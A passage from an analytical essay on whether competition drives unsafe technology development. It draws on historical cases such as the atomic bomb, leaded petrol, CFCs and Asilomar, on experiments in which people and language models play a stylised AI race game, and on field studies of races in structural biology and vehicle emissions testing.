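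None of these reasons depended on another country building a bomb. Japan had no serious prospect of building one, but the war against it gave the United States a strong reason to want a new weapon. Some leaders were also thinking about the next rival, the Soviet Union. Rotblat wrote that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was writing forty years later and admitted that he couldn't vouch for the exact words.

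Past spending also helped keep the atomic bomb project going. In March 1945, James Byrnes, a senior adviser, warned President Roosevelt that Congress would investigate relentlessly if the project produced nothing after costing around $2 billion. This gave officials a personal reason to finish it, a pattern known as escalation of commitment. Competition with Germany is therefore a much better explanation for why the project began than for why it continued.

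### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was about to have far more long-range missiles than the United States. The "missile gap" became an issue in the 1960 presidential election, which John F. Kennedy won. Intelligence estimates at first supported the warning:

| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | 100 possible in 1960, and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
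| February 1960 | 140 to 200 by mid-1961 |
| September 1961, after satellite photographs | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Actual number in 1961 | About 4 launchers |

The early estimates had some basis beyond hope and fear. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite in 1957, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. American analysts had few photographs, so they estimated how many missiles the Soviets could build, and the Soviets built far fewer.

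Institutional interest also seems to have affected the estimates. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, generally gave the highest figures, and the Army and Navy gave much lower ones, although all three had access to largely the same evidence. This resembles the test for motivated reasoning in which two groups of reviewers judge identical results, though the services may also have had different expertise.

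The build-up continued after the missile gap vanished. By 1967 the United States had more than 1,000 land-based long-range missiles. Its planners could argue that the Soviets would eventually build more, and by about 1970 the Soviets had caught up, though perhaps partly because the Americans had built so many.

### Sagan's three models

In "Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?" (1996), the political scientist Scott Sagan used three models to separate rivalry from other motives. In the security model, a state builds the bomb to deter a threat that it can't deter otherwise. In the domestic politics model, the bomb serves particular groups, such as scientists who want funding, officers who want a larger budget or politicians who want votes. In the norms model, a state builds or rejects the bomb because of what that choice symbolises, such as national greatness or respect for international rules.

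India first tested a nuclear bomb in 1974, ten years after its rival China. Under the security model, in which states build nuclear weapons to counter foreign threats, India should have responded urgently. Sagan pointed out that Indira Gandhi's government was very unpopular at the time of the test and that the test won it support. He argued that the Chinese threat explains the timing poorly, though he didn't claim it was irrelevant.

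South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them by 1991. The security model fits this case because Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending. The domestic model also fits, because the white government expected to lose power and may not have wanted its successors to inherit the weapons. Both changes came at once, so we can't tell from the outcome which mattered more.

Sagan used Ukraine to illustrate how norms can lead a state to give up nuclear weapons. Ukraine inherited nearly 2,000 strategic warheads from the Soviet Union and gave them up by 1996, partly to gain acceptance as a responsible new state. American money and pressure helped, and Ukraine never had full control of the weapons. Russia's invasions in 2014 and 2022 have made the decision look much worse for Ukraine, although nobody knows whether the warheads would have prevented the invasions.

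Sagan's security model is a competition explanation. His domestic model is closer to the profit explanation, since the people who decide gain budgets, votes or career advancement while others bear most of the risk.

### Leaded petrol

Companies can keep selling a harmful product for decades without anything like an arms race. In December 1921, Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors (GM), found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from "knocking", a form of uneven burning that wastes power. GM's researchers knew that ethanol also worked, but anybody could make ethanol, whereas GM could patent the use of lead. Lead was also cheaper to use, since a gallon of petrol needed only a few grams of it.

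As early as 1922, an official of the US Public Health Service called lead in exhaust fumes a serious menace to health. Midgley spent part of early 1923 recovering from lead poisoning. In October 1924, five workers died after exposure at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, and dozens more fell ill. At a press conference that month, Midgley washed his hands in the additive and breathed its vapour to show that it was safe.

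He had been poisoned, so he must have known that the concentrated liquid was dangerous. He may still have sincerely believed, as others readily did, that the traces in exhaust were harmless. A government committee reported in 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban, but it asked for further research. Industry paid for most of that research for about forty years. Its leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, held that companies should keep selling the additive until somebody proved it harmful.

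The company that GM and Standard Oil set up to sell the additive held the patent until 1947, so it had little direct competition in its first two decades. That did not make it more careful. It behaved like the single owner of the fish farms whose waste harms only the village downstream. Competition still played some part, because carmakers wanted more powerful engines than their rivals had.

The United States began seriously phasing out leaded petrol when the car industry's interests changed. In the 1970s carmakers needed catalytic converters to meet new pollution limits, and lead ruins converters. GM, which had sold its share of the lead additive business in 1962, now wanted unleaded fuel. Older cars still ran on leaded petrol, so the United States did not complete its ban for road vehicles until 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

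### Soviet programmes without shareholders

Soviet planners made a comparable choice with no prospect of profit. From about 1960 they diverted more and more water from the two rivers that fed the Aral Sea, then the world's fourth-largest lake, to grow cotton. By 2007 the sea had shrunk to about a tenth of its former area. Its fisheries had collapsed, and wind was carrying salt and pesticides from the dry bed into nearby towns.

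Soviet planners expected irrigation to shrink the Aral Sea, and some argued that the cotton would be worth more than the fish. Officials advanced by meeting production targets, and for years those in Uzbekistan reported cotton that did not exist in order to meet them. The Soviet Union had no foreign rival that would have drained the sea first. After independence in 1991, lock-in kept Uzbekistan irrigating its cotton, because so many jobs and so much export income depended on the crop.

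The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after its rival, the United States, had given up its own. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and in 1972 both countries signed a treaty banning such weapons. Soviet leaders then secretly enlarged their programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people.

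The treaty had no inspections. Ken Alibek, a senior manager in the programme who moved to the United States in 1992, said he had believed the Americans were cheating too. On that account, mistaken fear of a rival kept the programme going, and inspections might have reduced that fear. But the programme also served the people who ran it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, had won government funding for molecular biology by stressing its military uses.

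### Cases of restraint

Societies have also stopped, or at least paused, pursuing some technologies. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, collects cases in which somebody could have gained a lot from a technology but held back out of concern about harm that would not directly affect them. The group wants to learn when such concerns can overcome large incentives. It excludes cases where the technology was not worth much or the danger was mainly to the developer.

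In July 1974, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg asked biologists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared creating a new disease. The pause held until February 1975, when about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on rules that let most of the work resume under safer conditions. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and most American ones depended on government grants. The delay was also short, so nobody gave up much by waiting. The secret Soviet weapons programme was taking up the same techniques, and the scientists at Asilomar had no way to check whether this was happening.

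The United States gave up its supersonic airliner in March 1971, when Congress stopped paying for it. Opponents objected to the noise of sonic booms and to possible damage to the ozone layer. The aircraft also looked likely to lose money, and Boeing would not develop it without the government. Britain and France went ahead with Concorde, but only 14 entered airline service, and the United States lost little by stopping alone. Fear of a rival getting ahead matters less when there is little to gain. Such restraint can also be temporary. In June 2025, President Trump ordered regulators to lift the American ban on supersonic flight over land.

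CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, were worth much more. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned of the danger in 1974, and producers disputed it for years. In 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and amendments later turned the cuts it required into a phase-out.

A few large companies made most of the CFCs, and the biggest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that, on official American estimates, preventing skin cancer was worth so much that the United States would have gained by acting alone, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma. Cheating was also hard to hide. When factories in eastern China began using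 a banned CFC after 2012, monitoring stations detected the gas in the air, and emissions later fell.

Heritable gene editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls. Other scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that about 75 countries prohibited the practice and none expressly allowed it.

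Much of the restraint on embryo editing comes from stigma, since many clinics have the basic skills to do it and outsiders might never learn of an edited baby. The medical benefit has also been small, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can choose an unaffected embryo instead. Restraint will be harder to maintain if editing becomes safe and parents want to use it for other traits. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million to study embryo editing, so some investors already expect it to be worthwhile.

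| Case | What stopping cost | Substitute | Who had to stop | Could others check? | Stigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A few months' delay | The same work under safer conditions | A small number of laboratories | Partly, through grants and publications | Moderate, among scientists |
| US supersonic airliner | Little commercially, though jobs were lost | Ordinary jets | One government | Yes, through its public budget | Some, because of noise |
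| CFCs | A profitable product | Other chemicals, some from the same companies | A few large producers at first | Yes, by measuring the air | Some, especially for spray cans |
| Heritable gene editing | Little so far | Embryo screening | Many clinics | Poorly | Strong |

Under AI Impacts' strict definition, only parts of these cases qualify. The airliner offered too little reward, and DuPont gave up CFCs only when it had a substitute to sell. Biologists working with recombinant DNA were among the people at risk. Clinics that decline to edit embryos fit the definition better, but editing would also expose them to prosecution and disgrace. None of the four cases shows a group of rivals permanently giving up a highly valuable technology that had no substitute and that they could develop in secret.

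### Why a list of disasters can't show how often societies are trapped

Wright chose his cases because they seemed to have gone wrong, so they can't show how often societies fall into traps. Suppose historians know of 20 progress traps. Those 20 cases would look the same whether societies had faced 40 comparably dangerous technologies, half of which led to a trap, or 2,000, of which only 1% did.

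The same problem affects claims about causes. Suppose 19 of the 20 traps involved competition. If 95% of all technologies involve competition, 19 is the number to expect even if competition has no effect. To find out whether competition makes a trap more likely, a historian also has to count the competitive technologies that did no lasting harm.

Adding AI Impacts' cases of restraint to Wright's disasters helps, but both sets were chosen for their outcomes. Many successes also leave little trace, because an engineer who drops a dangerous idea has no reason to publish it. The worst failures could be missing too, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it.

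A fairer method would start with warnings instead of outcomes. Researchers could list every technology that experts called dangerous between, say, 1950 and 1980, including those whose dangers turned out to be imaginary. They could then record which ones people abandoned, made safer or kept using, and compare how many rivals there were, how large the reward was and whether substitutes were available. They would have to judge each warning by what people knew at the time.

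A single case can still refute a sweeping claim. Work on the atomic bomb, for example, continued after the rival that prompted it dropped out, so losing a rival does not always end a project. Comparing similar cases can also suggest causes. Midgley helped to invent both leaded petrol and CFC refrigerants, and DuPont manufactured both. The United States finished banning leaded petrol for road vehicles 74 years after the first official warning, whereas governments agreed to restrict CFCs 13 years after the first scientific warning. DuPont had substitutes for CFCs to sell, but environmental agencies and better instruments also existed by then, and two cases are too few to separate these causes.

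## What controlled experiments show

An experimenter can change one cause at a time, which rarely happens in history. If two groups do the same task and only one has a rival, the rival is the most likely reason for any difference in their behavior. The experiment closest to the AI race doesn't make this comparison, although its title implies that it found a cause.

### A race between two players

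In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each player represented a company in a race for "technological supremacy" and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward 1 step and Unsafe moved it 1.5. Unsafe also paid 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted about nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

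The winner could then suffer a "setback" and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds faced a 20% risk. Tied players faced the same risk as a winner, and a loser faced none.

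The table shows what a player could expect to earn over nine rounds if both players made the same choice every time.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Both Unsafe | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones. The other two rows are stag hunts, in which each player does best by matching the rival's choice. But players could mix Safe and Unsafe steps. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe step was enough to win the whole prize. Even at a maximum risk of 90%, that step carried only a 10% chance of a setback and was worth about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying Safe. Players in every group therefore had a strong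 incentive to cheat a little.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%. They also expected each person's willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither. Participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups.

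A third group, with a maximum risk of 10%, chose Unsafe 64% of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han added this group after seeing the earlier results, and it played months later. About 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the group with a 60% maximum risk, so the lower risk may not explain all of the difference between the two groups' choices.

The researchers then looked for patterns they hadn't predicted, using 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when the rival had just chosen it. Someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 70% of the time. Players who started with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

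The evidence for the finding in the title, that falling behind leads people to take risks, is much weaker. The finding holds for rounds after both players had chosen Safe, and it is statistically significant only when the analysis also includes each player's first choice. After a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate is in the opposite direction, with players who were ahead choosing Unsafe more often. In the analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance, the effects of the rival's choice and of race position both narrowly miss statistical significance.

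### The missing comparison

Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that competition makes risky development attractive, and that policy should aim to reduce competitive pressure. This may be true, but every participant had a rival, so the experiment doesn't show how people would choose without one. The researchers acknowledge that they kept the competition constant, and that their estimates of how one choice follows another don't establish cause.

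The observed patterns also have other explanations. A player who is unsure may copy the other person's choice because it looks like a hint about what is sensible. A player who is behind may choose Unsafe because it pays more in every round and losers can't suffer a setback. Someone certain of losing should therefore always choose Unsafe, even if they aren't afraid of anything.

A better test would add a group that plays the same task alone. Suppose a solo player is sure of the 100-point prize, earns 1 point for each Safe round and 2.4 for each Unsafe one, and faces the same setback rule with a maximum of 60%. Nine Safe rounds are worth 109 points, and replacing one of them with an Unsafe round lowers the expected total to about 103, so a well-informed player who wants money would never choose Unsafe. If solo players chose it 10% of the time instead of 56%, the race would explain most of the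 risk-taking, but if they chose it 45% of the time, most of it would come from something else, such as boredom or misunderstanding the rules.

Removing the rival also removes the need to be fast, so a third group would help separate the effects of rivalry and time pressure. Its members would also play alone, but would have to beat the number of steps an earlier participant had reached. They would have the same reason to hurry as people in the original race, but no live opponent to imitate or resent.

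The experiment provides even less evidence about bias. The gambles measured people's willingness to accept known odds. Someone who hates risk may still choose Unsafe after wrongly concluding that the danger is 1%, so a weak link between taste for risk and behaviour doesn't rule out misjudgement. The screen also showed each player's current risk, which left little to misjudge, and AI companies have no such display. To test for bias, an experimenter could hide the maximum risk, show players the results of a few past races, and pay them for accurate estimates of the risk. Lower estimates from players who had more to gain from Unsafe but saw the same results would suggest motivated reasoning.

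### The same race played by language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 340 of the human participants with seven AI language models, each of which played the two-player race against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%, while three Gemini models from Google ranged from 73% to 83%.

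The next table shows how often some of them chose Unsafe at each maximum risk. The second column shows Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model, a simulation in which higher-earning strategies spread through a population. Pham and colleagues recalculated it with strong selection, meaning that players nearly always copy whatever earns more.

| Maximum risk | Evolutionary model | People, from the second round on | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano | Gemini 3 Flash |
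|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.2% | 64.0% | 12.3% | 57.7% | 100.0% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 55.8% | 15.1% | 49.6% | 72.3% |
| 90% | 1.9% | 56.4% | 14.5% | 56.7% | 53.9% |

In the evolutionary model, players who respond only to the race's rewards almost stop choosing Unsafe at 90% risk, but the human participants carried on as before. This casts doubt on the view that people in a race simply respond to its rewards. To match the participants' behaviour, Fernández Domingos and Han had to assume very weak selection, under which a player who compares two strategies switches to one that earns 50 points more only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The participants could see the risk but may not have worked out what it meant for their earnings.

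Claude Opus 5 followed the rewards much more closely. It chose Unsafe on nearly every decision when the maximum risk was 10% and on almost none at 90%. Its overall Unsafe rate of 33% implies that it also stayed Safe at 60%. In each case, the two copies reached the better of the two outcomes where both players choose the same action. That is a good result in a stag hunt, but a copy of the same model is easier to predict than most rivals.

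The larger difference was that the models' games varied less than people's. Pham and colleagues sorted all the games by their sequence of moves and found eleven common patterns. People's games covered all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 game fell into two and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. A model could therefore match the average human rate and still be a poor stand-in for a group of people.

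Telling a model that its company's executive was highly tolerant of risk, rather than highly cautious, raised its share of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points. People's measured taste for risk, by contrast, had almost no relation to how they played.

It is also unclear whether language models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which wasn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. The seven models may do better, but Pham and colleagues didn't give them this test.

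The results don't confirm the human experiment either. Pham and colleagues reanalysed the original human data and got almost identical estimates, which checks the calculations but adds no new participants. Fernández Domingos and Han also co-authored both papers. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, so risk-taking did not rise steadily with the number of competitors, as several of the theoretical models predict it would. But adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, and again no model played without a rival.

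### Does competition make people behave worse?

In a much larger project, reported in *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues asked 45 research teams to each design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour. Each design had a competitive version and a control version without competition. The organisers then randomly assigned 18,123 participants to them.

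On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by about 0.085 standard deviations. That is less than half of what researchers usually call a small effect. If one participant who had competed and one who hadn't were picked at random, the one who hadn't would behave better about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if competition had no effect.

The true effect of competition varied widely between designs, with a standard deviation of 0.17 to 0.19, about twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten. Teams had also rated one another's designs for quality, and the higher-rated half gave no clear evidence that competition does harm.

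Some designs resemble a technology race more than others. In one, participants solved puzzles and reported their own scores, and those in the competitive version earned a bonus for reporting more correct answers than somebody else. Cheating helped them win, just as cutting safety helps a company go faster. In another, participants competed at a dull task for a £10 prize and then decided how much of 50p to give to charity. The contest was already over, so giving less couldn't help them win. That design tests whether competition changes people's values, but a race can be dangerous even if values stay the same. Of the 45 designs, 26 let bad behaviour improve a participant's chances of winning and 19 didn't. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference between the two kinds, though 45 designs are too few to rule out a modest one.

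### "Someone else would do it anyway"

The best-known experiment in this field, reported in Falk and Szech's *Morals and Markets* (2013), concerns markets rather than races. Participants chose between money and the life of a laboratory mouse. The mice were surplus animals, and the experimenters kept alive those that participants saved. According to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*, 46% of the 124 people who decided alone would let a mouse die for €10 or less. In the market version, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they reached a deal. About 72% of sellers accepted €10 or less, as did about 76% in a market with several buyers and sellers. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

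Breyer and Weimann (2014) soon disputed this in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, arguing that the results support the opposite conclusion. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) raised a more specific objection in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*. People who decided alone had made the choice once, whereas traders had bargained ten times, and Falk and Szech counted the lowest price each seller accepted in any of the ten rounds. This could make a large difference, because somebody with a 5% chance of giving in each round has about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten rounds.

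Bartling and colleagues therefore ran four versions of the experiment, with and without a market and with one round or ten. Participants could give up a donation that would pay for a leprosy patient's surgery, instead of a mouse. The original difference reappeared when they compared one solitary decision with ten rounds of trading, but they found that repetition, rather than the market, was responsible.

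In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman also gave people who decided alone as many rounds as the traders, and still found that markets made behaviour somewhat worse. Their more important result concerns whether one person's refusal makes a difference. Each trade earned the traders money and cancelled a donation for measles vaccines. In one market, each person could make only one trade per round, so anyone who refused reduced the total. In another, any trader could serve the entire market, so others could still make a trade that one person refused.

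In a market where refusing to trade made a difference, 16% of participants tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing and did comparatively large harm, while 83% did so in a market where refusing made no difference. In a third market, where people could make three trades each but refusing still made a difference, 32% tried to make such trades. The number of trades allowed therefore explains only a small part of the increase from 16% to 83%.

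This is good evidence for a structural explanation. Participants in all three markets considered the trades about equally inappropriate, so those who thought they were replaceable hadn't persuaded themselves that the trades were fine. Ziegler and colleagues also formed groups of people who all had roughly average moral preferences, and told them so. There was just as much harmful trading in these groups, so a ruthless minority wasn't responsible for it. In a further test, traders who saw information suggesting that others would trade became more active.

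An AI company reasons in the same way if it says that a rival would build a dangerous system anyway. The rules of this market made its participants replaceable, but whether an AI company is replaceable is a factual question, and the company may exaggerate how easily others could take its place. If a frontier AI company withdrew, its rivals might need months to catch up, and they might also slow down.

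### Too many entrants

The clearest experiment on bias keeps the competition the same and changes how people judge their chances. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), the economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo had groups of people decide privately whether to enter a market with room for only a few. The successful entrants shared $50 according to their rank, and every other entrant lost $10. If eleven people entered a market with room for four, seven would lose $10 each, and the entrants as a group would lose $20.

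In some rounds chance decided the players' ranking, and in others their scores on a quiz or set of puzzles did. The prizes and the number of possible rivals stayed the same. More people entered when skill mattered, and the entrants earned less in total. The most likely explanation is that many people overrated their own ability, though some may have entered because they enjoyed a test of skill.

The effect was largest among people who had volunteered after learning that skill at trivia would affect their earnings. These volunteers seem to have forgotten that the others had volunteered for the same reason. Most entrants expected entrants as a group to lose money but expected to make money themselves. Founders of AI companies could make the same mistake by comparing themselves with the average engineer, when their rivals are other people confident enough to start an AI company.

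People don't always overrate themselves. In experiments published in 2007 by the psychologists Don Moore and Daylian Cain, too many people entered contests on easy quizzes and too few entered contests on hard ones. Building frontier AI is hard, so this result would predict too few entrants, unless the people who consider entering are unusually confident. Camerer and Lovallo's participants also lost only their own money when they misjudged their chances. Their experiment shows that overconfidence can draw too many people into a contest, but it doesn't measure whether people underestimate a danger to others.

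### Role-playing an AI race

Simulation games look more like the real AI race. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025), Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues describe what facilitators saw in 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* over four years. The players, who have included policymakers, researchers and students, play governments and technology companies as AI becomes more powerful. Unlike the participants in the two-player race, they can negotiate.

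Some patterns recurred across games. Races between the players made the simulated world less stable. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them robust. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that international cooperation is crucial for avoiding a catastrophe.

This evidence is weaker than the number of games suggests. The designers decide in advance how dangerous AI is and how racing affects safety, so a disaster that follows a race partly reflects their assumptions. The facilitators also interpret what happens during play, and they may remember the dramatic games best. Players know the exercise is about the risks of AI, and nobody loses a job or a company by being careful. The games can still reveal moves that a simple model leaves out, such as stealing a rival's technology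 instead of racing it.

Facilitators could run a controlled experiment of 40 games with the same briefing. In a random half of them, the leading rival would announce a pause and inspectors would confirm it. Researchers who didn't know the purpose of the study could then record whether the other players slowed down, the point on which the theoretical models differ most.

### Small prizes and ordinary people

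In both the two-player race and the markets without pivotal traders, people were less restrained when they thought or saw that others weren't holding back, but only the market experiment shows that this caused them to be less restrained. Huber and colleagues' results suggest that competing for a prize does little harm in general, so the danger probably depends on specific features of a contest, such as whether one person's restraint achieves anything. Camerer and Lovallo show that overconfidence can increase the number of competitors even when the rewards stay the same. None of these experiments varied both rivalry and misjudgement of danger, so they can't show which matters more.

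The winner of the two-player race got only £2, and the session took about 20 minutes. Someone who would never gamble a company might gamble £2 for fun, but a prize worth billions could also tempt people who would be honest for £2. The small prize could therefore bias the results in either direction. Camerer and Robin Hogarth found in a 1999 review that raising the pay in experiments often changes average behaviour less than one might expect, but experimenters can't afford to test prizes anywhere near those in the AI industry.

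Using ordinary people as participants may be a smaller problem than it seems. In a 2015 review of experiments that gave the same task to students and professionals, the economist Guillaume Fréchette found that the two groups usually behaved alike. But an AI company's decisions, unlike an individual's, involve investors, lawyers and safety staff, any of whom may restrain the company or push it on. The company also has months to think about a decision that participants made within two minutes.

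A more serious difference is who suffers the harm. In the two-player race, a setback cost the winner money and left the rival unharmed, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt everybody. A 2008 experiment on climate change by Manfred Milinski and colleagues came closer to the AI case. Groups of six could pay into a common fund, and if the fund fell short of a target, everyone risked losing whatever money they had kept. Half of the groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, but only one in ten did when it was 50%, and none did at 10%. People responded to the size of the danger when they shared it, but half of the groups failed even at a known 90% risk and with no rival to beat.

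## What studies of real industries show about competition and safety

The experimental AI races had no comparison group without a rival, and the winner got £2. In real industries the stakes are higher, and some people face much more competition than others. Researchers can't assign rivals at random there, so the reliability of their studies depends on how well they rule out other differences.

### A race for credit

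Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which helps other scientists understand diseases and design drugs. They compete mainly for credit, because solving a structure rarely earns them money directly. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied 20,434 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores each structure on objective measures such as how much detail the data show.

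They estimated each protein's importance from facts scientists knew beforehand, such as its species and the number of earlier papers about it. Teams were about 60% more likely to race each other on important proteins (at the 90th percentile) than on unimportant ones (at the 10th). Teams also finished the important proteins two and a half months sooner, and their results scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on quality.

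Important proteins might be harder to solve, which could also lower the quality of their structures. Allowing for protein size barely changed Hill and Stein's result, but a better check was to compare ordinary laboratories with structural genomics consortia, publicly funded groups whose task is to map as many kinds of protein as possible. The consortia publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for ordinary laboratories, so they have much less to lose by coming second. If important proteins are harder, quality should fall with importance in both groups, and only the extra fall in the ordinary laboratories can be due to racing. The figures below are derived from Hill and Stein's estimates.

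| | Time spent on important proteins, compared with unimportant ones | Quality of important proteins, compared with unimportant ones |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laboratories | 2.5 months less | 0.65 standard deviations lower |
| Consortia | 1.8 months more | 0.26 standard deviations lower |
| Difference | 4.3 months | 0.39 standard deviations |

A drop of 0.39 standard deviations would move a typical structure from the middle of the quality ranking to about the 35th percentile. The consortia tend to solve smaller proteins, but this affects the comparison only if difficulty rises with importance more steeply for one group's proteins than for the other's. The consortia may also care somewhat about being first, and if they do, the comparison understates the effect of racing.

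In an experiment with hypothetical projects, Hill and Stein also told some of 309 structural biologists that another team was almost certainly doing the same work, and the rest that nobody was. Those with a rival said they would finish in 11 months instead of 17, but planned only 3.4% fewer quality checks, so competition affected their expected speed much more than their stated standards. Researchers in other sciences gave broadly similar answers.

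About 35% of structures from ordinary laboratories are too coarse for drug design by one common standard. Other scientists eventually redo many of them, but the first improvement takes three years on average. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Even the low figure may include the cost of structures that scientists would have redone anyway with better equipment.

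Structural biologists once had a custom that ended races early. When a scientist announced that they had grown crystals of a protein, others usually left that protein alone. The custom, which was never formally enforced, broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer. This suggests that voluntary restraint can work among a few rivals but may not last in a crowded field.

The AI race resembles this one in its secrecy and in the way the most valuable goals attract the most competitors. Scientists hurry for credit, which supports the view that taking profit out of AI would not end the AI race. The two races differ in that the harm from a rushed structure is small and another team can repair it.

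### What the loser really forfeits

Most models of races assume that the winner takes everything or nearly everything. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, tested this assumption on 1,611 races in which two or more teams had worked out the same protein structure before any of them published it. A team that came second still got about 44% of the two papers' citations. But its members' later work received 20% fewer citations, so losing did some lasting damage to their careers.

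Hill and Stein then asked 822 structural biologists what they would expect if they had just completed a very promising project. The right-hand column shows what happened in the most comparable real cases.

| | Scientists' average estimate | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first | 27% | 8% |
| Chance that the losing paper still gets published | 67% | 98% |
| Citations lost by the losing paper | 59% | 14% |

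Multiplying the first and last rows gives a rough estimate of the citations scientists expected to lose to competition. They expected to lose about 16% on average, but the actual loss was about 1%.

The gap between what the scientists expected and what happened may be smaller than it looks, because they may have been thinking of rivals with similar projects as well as identical ones, and the archive doesn't record projects that teams abandoned early. Teams that learned they had lost before they finished, but carried on, received 28% fewer citations than the winners, which is still less than half the drop the scientists expected.

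Structure and bias therefore both contribute to this race. Scientists do benefit from coming first, so even a well-informed scientist would hurry. But scientists also seem to overestimate the benefit, which gives them a reason to hurry more than they need to. Better information might slow them down a little, even if the rewards stayed the same.

AI companies could be making the same mistake, although a company that comes second may lose investors as well as prestige. If executives greatly overestimate how many customers they lose when a rival releases first, some of what looks like a rational response to competition is bias.

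### Customers who want a lenient inspector

In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet pollution limits. Drivers want their cars to pass because they pay for the repairs if a car fails, whereas everyone breathes the fumes if a dirty car passes. A garage that passes a dirty car may keep a customer who spends thousands of dollars a year on servicing and repairs.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The effect on pass rates was larger for older cars, whose tests are easier to rig. A mechanic can temporarily adjust an old car or test another car in its place, whereas tests of newer cars read faults from the car's own computer. This difference suggests that the higher pass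 rates were not simply due to cleaner cars in areas with more garages. New garages, which had few regular customers, were the most lenient.

However, the effect was very small. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) found in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* that one more competitor within 0.2 miles raised a New York garage's pass rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, from about 93%. They think these garages already had so many rivals that one more made little difference. Other evidence indicates that cheating was common. *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, by Pierce and Snyder, found that when a state tightened its limits, over half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

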